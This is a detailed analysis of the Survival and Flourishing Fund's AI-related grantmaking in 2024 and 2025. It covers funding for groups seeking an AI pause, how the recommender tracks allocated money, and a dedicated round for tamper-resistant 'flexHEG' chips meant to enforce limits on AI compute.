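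Charity law is a more serious possibility and may have deterred other donors, but it doesn't explain SFF's decision. American charities can lobby only within limits, and many foundations prefer to stay well below them. Elmore wrote in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that her group's political work excluded it from many common sources of charitable funding. But PauseAI US could take charitable donations through a sponsoring organisation, and it expected to keep its lobbying below the legal limit, roughly a fifth of its spending. SFF was also willing to fund lobbyists, and in the same 2024 round it recommended $1.62 million, the round's largest amount, for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety.

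The remaining explanation is the Recommenders' judgement of the campaign. The S-Process favours applicants with even one enthusiastic supporter, so a grant of zero is stronger evidence of low support than it would be under a majority vote. There were twelve Recommenders and more money than planned, but nobody with enough of the budget thought PauseAI US was the best use of the next dollar. They may have feared that protests would turn AI safety into a partisan issue, or doubted this organisation in particular. Tallinn could also have cut a small recommendation in his final adjustments, though nothing suggests that he did.

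MIRI's grant a year later makes it unlikely that SFF's Recommenders object to a halt in principle. They may be more comfortable with a halt when well-known researchers propose it in books and policy papers than when protesters demand it outside a company's office. But two organisations are weak evidence for this, especially as most of the Recommenders changed between the rounds. PauseAI US was also a young organisation with a handful of staff, while MIRI was about 25 years old.

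The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, did pay for the protests. Its *PauseAI US* (2026) records a recommended grant of $200,000 to raise public awareness and build community support for not developing powerful AI until people know how to keep it safe. The grant was the institute's decision, not SFF's. A grant of that size would not have been unusual for SFF, since 50 of its 88 recommendations in 2025 were for $200,000 or more.

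### How the shares changed from 2023 to 2025

The table applies the same rule to the 2024 round. It leaves out that year's smaller round for AI chips and the Initiative Committee's grants. The three 2024 recipients that passed money on to other groups count as field-building.

| Group | 2024 | Share | 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking a halt or ban | $0.05M | 0.3% | $1.61M | 4.7% |
| Advocacy, law and public persuasion | $3.72M | 19.6% | $7.19M | 20.9% |
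| Policy research and standards | $4.55M | 24.0% | $7.70M | 22.4% |
| Technical safety research | $2.72M | 14.3% | $4.62M | 13.4% |
| Evaluation and forecasting | $1.15M | 6.1% | $3.50M | 10.2% |
| Field-building | $3.00M | 15.8% | $3.57M | 10.4% |
| Biosecurity | $0.46M | 2.4% | $2.31M | 6.7% |
| Other | $3.34M | 17.6% | $3.83M | 11.2% |
| Total | $19.01M | 100% | $34.33M | 100% |

The round grew by 81%, but advocacy, policy research and technical research kept nearly the same shares. That is surprising, because the Recommenders change and the donor can alter how much he relies on each of them. The larger changes were in grants to individual organisations. MIRI's grants rose from $54,000 to $1.607 million, SecureDNA's from $128,000 to $1.5 million, and the AI Futures Project's from $505,000 to $2.035 million. Together these three account for 29% of the round's increase.

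The increase in MIRI's funding is the most relevant change to a pause, but it is also the least certain to be a trend, because MIRI's 2024 grant may have been small only because it asked for little. Another 2024 grant could also belong in the halt group. It gave $135,000 to AGI Inherent Non-Safety, a project whose name refers to the idea that nobody can make human-level AI safe. The grant counts here as technical research. Moving it to the halt group would raise that group's 2024 share to 1%, still far below its 2025 share.

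Within advocacy, the money moved from one organisation to several. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund received 44% of the group's total. It and its parent, the Center for AI Safety, received $2.77 million from the round, and Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety* lists about $1 million more from the Initiative Committee. In 2025 the round recommended $1.06 million for the two together, while funding for the AI Policy Institute rose from $142,000 to $1.635 million and funding for Encode rose from $50,000 to $516,000. Tallinn was on the Center for AI Safety's board by the end of 2023, so one would not expect this change if the Recommenders were simply following his connections.

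Shares for 2023 would be harder to interpret, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) included the money from Lightspeed Grants in its announcement for the second half of that year. Individual recipients are easier to follow. Longterm Wiki lists $189,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, in July 2023. SFF recommended $518,000 and $777,000 for it in the next two rounds. Holtman Systems Research, which works on AI standards, received $269,000 in January 2023, and then shared recommendations of $184,000 and $328,000 with the AI Standards Lab. SFF was paying for work on AI rules before Tallinn spoke of moving from research towards more direct action in 2024.

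The range of causes SFF funds has probably narrowed over time. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports an impression that earlier rounds gave more to reducing the risk of nuclear war, preparing for disasters in general and comparing causes with one another, though it did not analyse those years in the same depth. Some of the change may also come from recipients changing their work. The analysis considered only their last two years of work, because many earlier grantees had recently switched to AI. When a grantee switches, SFF's grants look more concentrated on AI even if it keeps funding the same organisations.

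## Hardware governance: a priority that received its own funding round

The 2024 shares above leave out a small round that funded only work on AI chips that monitor their own activity and block uses that break agreed rules. The round distributed $4.1 million, about a tenth of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave that year. This means of enforcing a pause received roughly eighty times the $50,000 or so that SFF's ordinary 2024 round recommended for groups openly seeking a halt.

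### Why a pause depends on chips

Companies train frontier models on AI accelerators, chips built to do vast numbers of simple calculations at once. A training run takes tens of thousands of these chips, and only a few firms can make them.

Tallinn was already considering chip regulation in 2019, when he gave Palladium the interview *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*. He said that algorithms are very hard to regulate, but satellites can observe how many processors a site has and how much energy it uses. He therefore thought governments should prepare to regulate computing power as they regulate nuclear materials, although he wasn't asking them to start yet. He joked that humanity's remaining lifetime might be better measured in processor cycles than in years, because every new processor uses up the cycles faster.

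By 2023 he no longer wanted to wait, and he told the news site Semafor that the best thing governments could do was to cap the computing power that companies may use to train new models. In the spring 2024 interview on Manifold where he proposed chips that shut down without signed tokens, he also said he was leaning towards constraints built into AI systems, whether in hardware or through mathematical proof. Two years later, on the same podcast, he did not propose any controls on chips, but he still thought of hardware as a bottleneck. He had heard that the war in Iran was holding up data centres in the Middle East, and he called this great news for AI safety.

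Tallinn wants a pause that would still let people use existing models. Counting chips from a satellite isn't enough to verify such a pause, because a data centre running an existing model for customers can look much like one training a banned successor.

In a discussion of AI treaties published by the Center for Humane Technology, the policy researcher Tim Fist compares checking on a rival's AI work to monitoring nuclear tests. Seismic stations can detect a nuclear explosion from far away, which made possible a treaty banning all nuclear tests. But the treaty has not come into force because several countries, including the United States, haven't ratified it.

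*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the memo that introduced the idea behind SFF's round, proposes a chip that would block forbidden calculations before they run. It argues that having inspectors look for violations afterwards, as they do with most laws, may not work for AI, because if the violation is a catastrophe, nobody may be left in a position to punish it.

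### How a flexHEG works

A flexHEG, or flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would combine an ordinary AI accelerator with a guard that the owner cannot remove. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, interim report, August 2024) describes one possible design.

The accelerator and its memory sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the secure processor. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the secure processor, which can read, encrypt or block it. Another connection, the interlock, stops the accelerator from carrying out instructions that the secure processor hasn't approved.

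The enclosure protects both chips from the owner. A mesh of fine conductors runs through its walls, and sensors measure the mesh's electrical properties, which change if somebody cuts into it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. If they detect an attempt to break in, the device erases its secret keys and permanently disables the accelerator, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. Manufacturers have protected small cryptographic devices with enclosures like this for more than twenty years.

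The rules are software on the secure processor, so governments could change them without replacing the hardware. The processor accepts a new version only if enough of the authorised parties have signed it. For example, if five governments hold keys and an update needs four signatures, three of them cannot impose a rule on the other two. To keep owners from ignoring updates, each chip would also stop working unless it received a new licence from time to time. The licence could arrive by any route, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection.

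To limit the size of a training run, the secure processors would track computation with signed receipts. Suppose an agreement allows 100 units of computation per model. One chip uses 40 units to produce an intermediate result, and another uses 35 to produce a second. Each chip's secure processor signs a receipt for the amount and sends it along with the result. If a third chip were about to combine the two results in a step that takes 30 more units, the total would reach 105, so its secure processor would block the step.

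A company could use the same records to prove, without revealing much, that it had not used certain training data or that it had run required safety tests. A secure processor that holds the full details of a training run could certify that the run used less than the permitted amount of computing power and disclose nothing else.

This hardware could support three of the six policy priorities on Tallinn's website. Receipts could supply much of the evidence for certifying a data centre. For speed limits, the essay Keep the Future Human suggests letting a regulator cap how fast a chip runs a model. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), one of the interim report's four writers, went further and imagined a tradable permit, like a taxi medallion, for each advanced AI agent. Issuing only 50,000 permits would keep the world's population of such agents to the size of a city rather than a nation.

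An off-switch would mean not renewing the licences. How quickly that worked would depend on how long each licence lasted. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example. If the renewal dates were spread evenly, the average chip would keep running for about six weeks after a decision to stop, and some would run for almost three months, which might be long enough to finish a training run. Dalrymple wants chips to be able to receive new rules about every ten minutes, so that governments could also use the controls in an emergency.

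### What remains unsolved

Petrie and colleagues were confident in 2024 that some version of the design would work, but less sure that it could be secure enough without making the chips much slower or more expensive.

Heat is one difficulty, because an accelerator gives off far more of it than the small devices that today's enclosures protect. Petrie and colleagues calculate that a 700-watt chip behind a copper wall two centimetres thick would run about 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. They think this is probably solvable, perhaps with liquid cooling inside the enclosure. Encrypting all the traffic between chips would take computing power equal to about 3% of that of an Nvidia H100, a leading accelerator of the time, though this is a rough estimate.

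The device must also avoid destroying itself by mistake. A few false alarms might be tolerable, since accelerators often fail anyway, but a faulty update could stop a huge number of chips at once. Governments would need a way to recover from faulty updates and from lost or stolen signing keys, and attackers must not be able to use it too.

Nobody knew how well even the best existing enclosures would hold up against a determined government. In February 2025 Dalrymple was confident that programmers could make the software free of exploitable bugs, but less confident about protecting the hardware from physical attack. He divided the design into six problems and said not all of them were completely solved.

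The memo had predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker that considered funding a dedicated flexHEG organisation that year, estimated that working devices would take two to three years. The estimates are compatible because a laboratory demonstration is much easier to build than a product a government could rely on, and a government would need such a product to enforce a pause.

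### Objections to controls on chips

Even a finished flexHEG may come too late. The interim report's target was a design that manufacturers could produce at scale within two to four years, and data centres would still be full of older chips after that. Tallinn expects dangerous AI within years, possibly before those chips are replaced. Longview therefore preferred mechanisms that engineers could add to existing chips or install as software updates. These would probably be less secure, but having a weak check ready when governments agree to a pause is more useful than getting a strong one three years later. Governments could also put guards and inspectors in the data centres. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) calls direct physical control the most straightforward method, but notes that companies often put their chips in places with little oversight, where theft and unauthorised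 use are harder to prevent.

A hostile state could also take the chips apart. The memo requires that nobody have any technically viable way round the checks. Longview doubts that anyone can meet this standard against a country that doesn't mind being caught. It thinks the devices would work best against those who would cheat only if they could hide it. SFF replies that attacks only need to be expensive to repeat. Defeating one chip in a laboratory achieves little if a training run needs tens of thousands and each requires separate, delicate work that often fails.

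That reply is convincing for a treaty. A country that openly breaks the seals on its chips has left the agreement. The devices couldn't force it back in, but the other countries would at least have a warning.

The objection about power is harder to answer. A chip that a government can switch off remotely could help it spy on people or shut down its opponents' computers. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design, preventing the chip from sending out information without its owner's permission, and requiring several parties to sign each rule. They would also let owners return permanently to a basic set of rules that might limit only how many chips can work together.

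These protections weaken an off-switch. If every owner can return to the basic rules, no group of governments can turn everything off. Governments could still break up the large clusters that frontier training needs, which is most of what a pause requires. But they couldn't stop a dangerous model already running on a small cluster.

Without the basic rules, requiring signatures creates the opposite problem. If five governments hold keys and every licence renewal needs four signatures, any two of them can stop all the world's AI chips by refusing to sign. Someone who badly wants a pause might like that, but a hospital that depends on existing AI tools would not, nor would a government whose rivals held two of the keys.

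Rivals also have to trust that the secure processor has no backdoor. Petrie and colleagues suggest comparing randomly selected chips with the published design, or buying secure processors from three manufacturers and accepting the result that at least two processors agree on. Longview still considered backdoors a possible major barrier to trust.

Trust would be harder still if one country wrote the rules. Longview wants such devices partly to enforce American export controls, by proving where a chip is. The United States could use them to hold back its rivals while its own companies carried on, which would give China a reason to make chips without the device and might speed up the race. Dalrymple suggests that one country could start the system and share control later, because an update can change who has to approve future updates. That is technically neat, but whoever held the keys first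 would have to agree to give some of them up.

Better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit on computation. If researchers halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years companies could stay within the limit and build what would once have taken eight times as much. Under flexible rules, governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to agree each time. For someone who wants a pause, this is a reason to treat chip controls as a way to gain time.

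### The 2024 round

In its call for applications, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to distribute $1 million to $4 million. The round had its own Recommenders and, unlike other SFF rounds, did not require applicants to request a Speculation Grant. Companies, charities and individuals could apply. SFF wanted documented prototypes within twelve months and offered to pay more for faster work.

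The Survival and Flourishing Fund's results page of the same title names two of the four Recommenders, Matthew "Vaniver" Gray and Richard Mallah. The other two remain anonymous. The Funders were Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Blake Borgeson.

| Recipient | Tallinn | FLI | Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,094,000 | $0 | $135,000 | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil, Security Layers Project | $682,000 | $0 | $96,000 | $778,000 |
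| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | $547,000 | $0 | $17,000 | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California | $0 | $493,000 | $19,000 | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $376,000 | $0 | $85,000 | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $0 | $254,000 | $17,000 | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $0 | $209,000 | $24,000 | $233,000 |
| Mila | $0 | $23,000 | $6,000 | $29,000 |
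| Center for AI Safety | $0 | $21,000 | $1,000 | $22,000 |
| Total | $2,699,000 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $4,099,000 |

SFF lists the purpose of every grant as general support, though Earendil's is limited to the two named projects. No Recommender publicly disendorsed any of the grants.

Tallinn's money went only to companies, and the Future of Life Institute's only to universities and nonprofits. This split probably had more to do with paperwork than with the Funders' preferences, because SFF has an arrangement for paying companies, while a charity such as the institute can more easily support a university. If so, the two Funders were dividing a single list, and the companies' 74% share of the money reflects the Recommenders' view of them.

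Applicants had to say what they would deliver and when, such as a recorded demonstration with published software and circuit diagrams. By default, they also had to make their work free for anyone to use, except for details that would help people defeat the tamper protection. These conditions are much firmer than SFF's usual ones, but the results page doesn't include what each recipient promised. An outsider who found a recipient's prototype might not know whether SFF had paid for it or whether it was late.

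SFF's Initiative Committee separately made a $500,000 hardware grant to Saturn Data. Adding it to Tallinn's share of the round brings the total to about $3.2 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that his donations paid for $51 million of grants that year. Hardware of this kind therefore received roughly 6% of his giving, a serious commitment to one technical idea but a small part of his philanthropy.

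### Whether the idea needed its own round

The Recommenders decided which hardware projects were good and how much each should get, but they did not choose the subject. SFF told applicants that it wouldn't consider projects outside the call's scope, so the panel did not have to decide whether a tamper-proof enclosure was a better use of money than a campaign or a biosecurity laboratory.

The people who designed the technology were also close to those who organised the round. The call listed a contact at SFF named Nora, presumably Nora Ammann, who wrote the interim report with Petrie, Aarne and Dalrymple. The report thanks Andrew Critch, who set up SFF. The memo invited funders to reuse its wording and said that one or more of them would probably open a call soon. Tallinn had publicly described his token-dependent chips a few months earlier, and had praised Dalrymple's work on AI systems that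 prove their plans are safe. This does not establish who first proposed the round, but the subject clearly came from Tallinn's circle, not from a vote of evaluators.

It is less clear that hardware would have lost in an open competition. Applications for the ordinary 2024 round closed on 15 July, more than a month before the interim report came out, and engineers could hardly have applied to build a flexHEG before anyone had published a description of one. They could have proposed other secure chips, but university hardware labs wouldn't naturally seek money from a fund devoted to the survival and flourishing of sentient life.

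So there may have been few suitable applicants until SFF asked for them. Once it did, the Recommenders found slightly more work worth funding than the $4 million SFF had planned for. Longview also issued a call in 2025, offering $2 million to $10 million, and advertised for people who might found a flexHEG organisation. It would have had little reason to do this if good applications were already arriving.

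A shortage of applicants and a subject fixed in advance can both be part of the explanation, since fixing the subject is a good way to attract applicants. The 2025 round is a partial test, because by then the idea was public and several teams had money and some experience. The seven main groups in the 2025 classification include no recipient that mainly builds secure chips, and they do not include Amodo Design, Earendil or TamperSec. A small hardware project could be among the 22 entries under "Other".

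This suggests that Recommenders who could choose freely gave the engineering little priority. But the teams may not have applied, since their grants were recent and meant to cover about a year's work. SFF supported hardware governance indirectly in its ordinary 2025 round. It recommended grants for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Aarne worked, and for a centre at RAND, the American research organisation whose report on such mechanisms SFF had recommended to flexHEG applicants. It recommended a much larger grant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how governments could build and use an off-switch.

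The 2025 Recommenders were therefore willing to fund people who work out what rules the chips should enforce. Funding engineers to build the chips is a different decision, because prototypes are expensive and few AI safety evaluators know enough about circuit design to judge them. A separate round let SFF choose a panel to evaluate this work. The engineers might have received little funding in an open round even if every panelist wanted a pause.

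## Whether evaluators or organisers made the grants broader

The panel for the chip round couldn't choose the round's subject. In SFF's ordinary rounds, the Recommenders can fund any eligible applicant, so a grant for something Tallinn seldom talks about may reflect their choices. It may also reflect how the organisers designed the round, or how much Tallinn relies on each Recommender.

### The money each Track directed

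The 2024 and 2025 figures below come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcements of those years' results. Each average per Recommender is the total divided by the number of Recommenders.

| | Planned for 2025 | Directed in 2025 | Average per Recommender | Directed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track (six people) | $6M to $12M | $14.97M | $2.5M | $11.78M |
| Freedom Track (three people) | $2M to $4M | $13.99M | $4.7M | $3.29M |
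| Fairness Track (three people) | $2M to $4M | $1.80M | $0.6M | $2.26M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | no estimate | $3.58M | | $1.69M |

SFF normally distributes more than it estimates. According to its list of announcements, it did so in every round of 2023 and 2024, and in the first half of 2023 it distributed $21 million after expecting $10 million. But the Freedom Track directed three and a half times the top of its estimated range, while the Fairness Track directed less than the bottom of its range.

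The three Freedom Recommenders account for 70% of the round's growth from 2024 to 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz and Nell Watson served on that Track in both years, along with a third person who was anonymous both times. Since Tallinn sets how much each Recommender directs, most of the growth was his choice.

It is less clear why the Fairness Track fell short. Tallinn may have relied little on its Recommenders, or they may have run out of applicants they wanted to fund, as individual Recommenders did in 2021. The average Freedom Recommender directed almost eight times as much as the average Fairness Recommender, although the organisers had planned the same budget for both Tracks. For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund again planned $2 million to $4 million for each Track, so the organisers evidently didn't treat $14 million as the Freedom Track's new size.

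### The evaluators and their views

Nine of the twelve Recommenders in 2025 let SFF publish their names. Those named on the Main Track were Malo Bourgon, Nate Soares, Nathan Labenz and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

Bourgon and Soares run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Labenz hosts a podcast about AI and has argued for adopting existing systems quickly while pausing the race to build much larger ones, a position close to Tallinn's. Ó hÉigeartaigh has worked on existential risk at Cambridge for more than a decade and favours cooperation with China on AI. All four already think AI could cause a catastrophe, though they would disagree about much else.

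Of those on the Freedom Track, Mowshowitz writes about AI nearly full time and Watson works on AI ethics. In the December 2026 post by Mowshowitz and Balsa Research, Mowshowitz wrote that AI has to be his central focus but that other things matter too, partly because people need some hope for the future. Balsa campaigns to reform the Jones Act, an American law that restricts shipping between American ports. So a person can expect disaster from AI and still want to fund work unrelated to it.

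The Fairness Track's three Recommenders were Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Bálint Gyevnár and Irene Solaiman. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, has argued that AI could bring about an existential catastrophe gradually, through many smaller harms that weaken society, as well as through a sudden takeover. She and Gyevnár have also argued that AI safety covers much more than extinction. Solaiman works on policy at Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, and studies how AI systems affect society. Tallinn thinks solving such problems won't prevent extinction, so this panel's outlook differs from his more than any other panel's does.

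SFF named only six of its 2024 Recommenders, half the panel, so we can compare it only roughly with the 2025 panel. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write *AI 2027*, sat on the Main Track with Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus. None of the three is among the named Recommenders for 2025. The other three named in 2024 were Watson, Mowshowitz and Solaiman.

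Still, the Main Track's choices changed a lot between the two years, though its total rose by only 27%. Its recommendations for the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the research training programme MATS fell from a combined $2 million to $562,000, while those for the AI Futures Project, the AI Policy Institute and SecureDNA rose from $171,000 to $3.9 million. These are six of the largest changes, so they exaggerate the overall shift. But the organisers hadn't redesigned the Main Track, and the new Recommenders apparently thought less of technical research and training than their predecessors did. Other possible explanations are that applicants asked for different amounts, or that Tallinn relied on different people within the Track.

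### What each Track paid for

The next table divides each Track's 2025 money among the same groups as before.

| Group | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking a halt or ban | 0.3% | 11.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Advocacy, law and public persuasion | 22.7% | 20.0% | 4.0% | 26.0% |
| Policy research and standards | 15.8% | 23.1% | 66.4% | 25.6% |
| Technical safety research | 9.4% | 13.5% | 16.9% | 28.6% |
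| Evaluation and forecasting | 15.9% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 6.1% |
| Field-building | 13.9% | 9.3% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Biosecurity | 14.5% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Other | 7.5% | 15.7% | 10.2% | 9.3% |

Nearly all the money in the halt group came from the Freedom Track, as did 57% of the money in "Other". In this round, then, the same three evaluators came closest to Tallinn's call for a moratorium and also went furthest outside his concerns. This may be because both kinds of grant depend on evaluators willing to back work their colleagues wouldn't.

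The Main Track directed 94% of the money for biosecurity, the second danger on Tallinn's list, and also favoured the forecasters he trusts. The Fairness Track put two-thirds of its money into policy research and none into efforts to halt AI development, as one would expect from people who study AI's effects on society.

Little of the Freedom Track's money went to work obviously connected to freedom. SFF intends the Track to support free speech, privacy and private property, and to keep self-governing territories sovereign so they can try different rules for technology. An international halt to AI development conflicts somewhat with that last aim, although SFF makes an exception for technologies that harm other territories. Yet the Track's largest recommendation was for MIRI. The Track's Recommenders seem to have followed their own views about AI more than its theme.

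Applicants could flag their projects as relevant to freedom, fairness or both. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's breakdown of the 2025 round shows $18.91 million going to applications with neither flag, $10.71 million to those with both, $3.6 million to those flagged only for fairness and $1.11 million to those flagged only for freedom. Applications with the freedom flag therefore received $11.82 million from all evaluators combined. The Freedom Recommenders directed $13.99 million, so at least $2.2 million of their money went to applicants who hadn't flagged their work as relevant to freedom. The true figure is probably far higher, since the $11.82 million includes any money the other Recommenders gave to applicants with that flag.

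The flags are weak evidence of a project's purpose. Applicants had little to lose by ticking both boxes and might have attracted two more sets of sympathetic readers. This may be why applications with both flags received three times as much money as those flagged for fairness alone.

### Whether conflicts of interest explain MIRI's grant

The Freedom Track provided $1,561,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000, and the Main Track provided the other $46,000. Bourgon and Soares presumably recused themselves from decisions about MIRI.

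The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement of the round contains no conflict-of-interest rule. SFF may have one elsewhere, or Alexander and Turan may have abstained without being told to. Some figures from 2024 would be consistent with abstention. Alexander was a Main Recommender that year, and the AI Futures Project, which later published the scenario he helped to write, received $71,000 from the Main Track and $352,000 from the Freedom Track. In 2025, when Alexander was not a named Recommender, the project received $1.53 million from the Main Track. Turan had led the AI Objectives Institute before he joined Metaculus, and the institute received $538,000 in 2024, none of it from the Main Track.

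But each case has another explanation. The AI Futures Project was little known in 2024 and famous by the following summer. The AI Objectives Institute works on using AI to help groups deliberate, which fits the Fairness Track, the source of most of its money.

MIRI's own record is the best evidence against an explanation based only on conflicts. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $54,000 for MIRI, all from the Freedom Track. Neither Bourgon nor Soares was a named Recommender, though one of them could have been an anonymous one. The simplest explanation is that somebody on the Freedom Track liked MIRI in both years and had far more money to spend in the second.

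Even if Bourgon and Soares abstained in 2025, four other Main Recommenders were free to support MIRI. Their $46,000 could reflect indifference, but it could also reflect the order of funding. If the Freedom Recommenders put in their $1.5 million early, the Main Recommenders may have wanted MIRI to have that much and seen no reason to add more.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's simulations of a larger budget support this in part. The same evaluators would have given MIRI $30,000 more with another $5 million to spend, and $160,000 more with another $15 million, so they evidently thought MIRI had nearly enough. But the simulations only added money to what MIRI was already getting, so they are little evidence of how the four would have valued the first million if the Freedom Track hadn't supplied it.

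Abstentions could also have lowered MIRI's standing with the Synthetic Mean Recommender. Two abstentions among twelve people would have cut MIRI's average value by a sixth if the software counted them as zeros, but would have had no effect if it left them out of the average. SFF hasn't explained which method the software uses.

The Main Track also recommended a smaller grant of $251,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program. MIRI receives half of that program's money on its behalf. Someone who stood aside from MIRI's own application would not necessarily have stood aside from this one.

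So conflicts of interest might explain why the Main Track's figure is so low, but they can't explain the Freedom Track's high figure, which required at least one Freedom Recommender to want MIRI funded generously and Tallinn to supply the budget.

### The applicants that the average favoured

Most of FAR AI's $919,000, by contrast, came from the simulated evaluator, which provided $676,000. The Fairness Track added $170,000, the Main Track $63,000 and the Freedom Track $10,000. FAR AI had been a favourite of the previous year's Main Track panel, which provided $313,000 of its $383,000, but in this round it was the compromise choice.

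The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had a similar result. It received $431,000 from the simulated evaluator, $318,000 from the Fairness Track, $7,000 from the Freedom Track and nothing from the Main Track. Together, FAR AI and GovAI received 31% of the money that the simulated evaluator directed.

Matching Pledges may have helped, since both groups chose the rate that should earn the largest boost. But the Effective Institutions Project chose the same rate and got nothing from the simulated evaluator, while Lightcone Infrastructure got only $40,000. A pledge at that rate evidently isn't enough without fairly wide support.

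When the software treated all the Recommenders alike, the money moved towards the choices of those whose outlook was furthest from Tallinn's. The simulated evaluator put 63% of its money into recipients that the Fairness Track also funded, compared with 11% for the Main Track and 14% for the Freedom Track. The three Fairness Recommenders had a quarter of the influence over the average, but under Tallinn's own arrangement they directed only about a twentieth of the round.

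This may overstate how much the average evaluator agreed with the Fairness Track. Its Recommenders had so little to spend that their favourite applicants probably still needed money, whereas the Main and Freedom Tracks had enough to meet their favourites' needs. There would then have been more unmet need among the Fairness Track's favourites for the simulated evaluator to fund.

The simulated evaluator's small budget also limits the comparison. The evaluator was never used to decide whether to fund MIRI, SecureDNA or the AI Futures Project from the first dollar, so its zero for MIRI doesn't show what would have happened if Tallinn had followed the average throughout.

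### Grants that some Recommenders disowned

Ovelle Bio, a fertility company, is the clearest case of evaluators directing money somewhere unexpected. The Main Track directed $559,000 to it and the simulated evaluator $108,000, while the Freedom and Fairness Tracks gave it nothing. At least two Recommenders publicly disendorsed the result. Speculators, who were outside the panel, had already awarded the company $305,000.

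SFF gives no reason for the grant. Someone worried about AI might think that better fertility technology could eventually let parents have more intelligent children, who might handle powerful technology more wisely. If that was the reason, then without a long pause in AI development the children would be born too late to help. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, when a child born in 2027 would be 13.

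SFF attached a disendorsement to only three of its 168 recommendations in the main 2024 and 2025 rounds. The other two, for the Charter Cities Institute and Zig Zag Technology, came entirely from the Freedom Track. The three total $816,000, or 1.5% of the money.

MIRI's grant, the one closest to Tallinn's call for a moratorium, has no asterisk, which means that no Recommender disowned it. A grant to a fertility company drew more open opposition. Perhaps no Recommender thought that campaigning for a halt did more harm than good. Some may also have found it awkward to publicly denounce an organisation when two of its leaders had spent months on the same panel.

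### What the Freedom and Fairness Tracks added

The organisers created the two specialised Tracks in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls a society fair when morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's chances in life, and free when people can pursue their goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. AI could help with both, but it could also let people entrench advantages they already have, and it could make controlling others much easier.

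SFF says the Tracks aren't meant to support left-wing or right-wing politics in general. It suggests that someone who cares strongly about freedom or fairness may need to work toward consensus across parties, because deep and lasting changes often depend on it.

Some recipients got money from a specialised Track and none from the Main Track, which is one measure of what the specialised Tracks added. In 2024 there were 31 such recipients, and their recommendations totalled $4.3 million, or 23% of the round. In 2025 there were 28, with $4.5 million, or 13%. The two specialised Tracks' combined spending nearly tripled between those rounds, from $5.6 million to $15.8 million, but nearly all the extra money went to organisations that the Main Track also funded.

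The Fairness Track changed most between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 it gave 93% of its money to nine recipients that neither of the other Tracks funded, including university researchers at Brown, Berkeley and Rhode Island. This made the grants broader, since academics who study how algorithms treat disadvantaged people rarely get money from funders worried about extinction. None of the nine appears in the 2025 results, when only 28% of the Track's money went to recipients the other Tracks didn't fund. Much of the rest went to established AI governance groups such as GovAI.

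This may have happened because the academics didn't reapply or because the new panel preferred policy institutes. When a round has more money, each Track also funds applicants further down its list, so some extra overlap between Tracks was likely anyway. But giving a Track its own Recommenders and a planned budget doesn't guarantee that its grants will stay broad. SFF set up the Fairness Track to support a neglected value, and in its second year the Track had less money and more conventional recipients.

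A larger budget would have funded some applicants that received nothing in the actual round. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's simulation of a budget $5 million larger, $580,000 goes to an applicant sponsored by Manifold for Charity and $360,000 to the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence. How broad the grants are therefore depends partly on how much Tallinn decides to spend, whatever the Recommenders or organisers prefer.

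### The theme rounds

The organisers have much more influence over the grants in the 2026 Theme rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement than in the Tracks. Each Theme round restricts Recommenders to one subject, while the Tracks let them put money almost anywhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund wanted to fund work that might not have found support in earlier rounds, which implies that the organisers thought their usual evaluators or applicants hadn't produced enough variety by themselves.

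SFF links each theme to AI, with varying success. For climate change, it says AI could speed up the move to clean energy but also increase demand for energy. It admits that AI's present effect on the environment is tiny globally. It chose carbon emissions partly because they are easy to measure and already matter everywhere. The round also accepted applications unrelated to AI, such as carbon capture and restoring ecosystems. Somebody who expects AI to threaten humanity within a few years would have no particular reason to choose these now, even if they are excellent causes.

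The argument for animal welfare has a closer connection to AI. SFF is highly confident that animals are sentient, and its mission covers all sentient life, which would be reason enough to include animal welfare. It adds that the moral rules people adopt now may enter AI systems through laws, norms and training. If people learn to weigh the interests of less powerful creatures, AI systems might too. This assumes that developers can reliably give an AI system society's values, which is much of what alignment researchers are still trying to achieve. Without that ability, a society that treats animals well could still build an AI that is indifferent to everyone.

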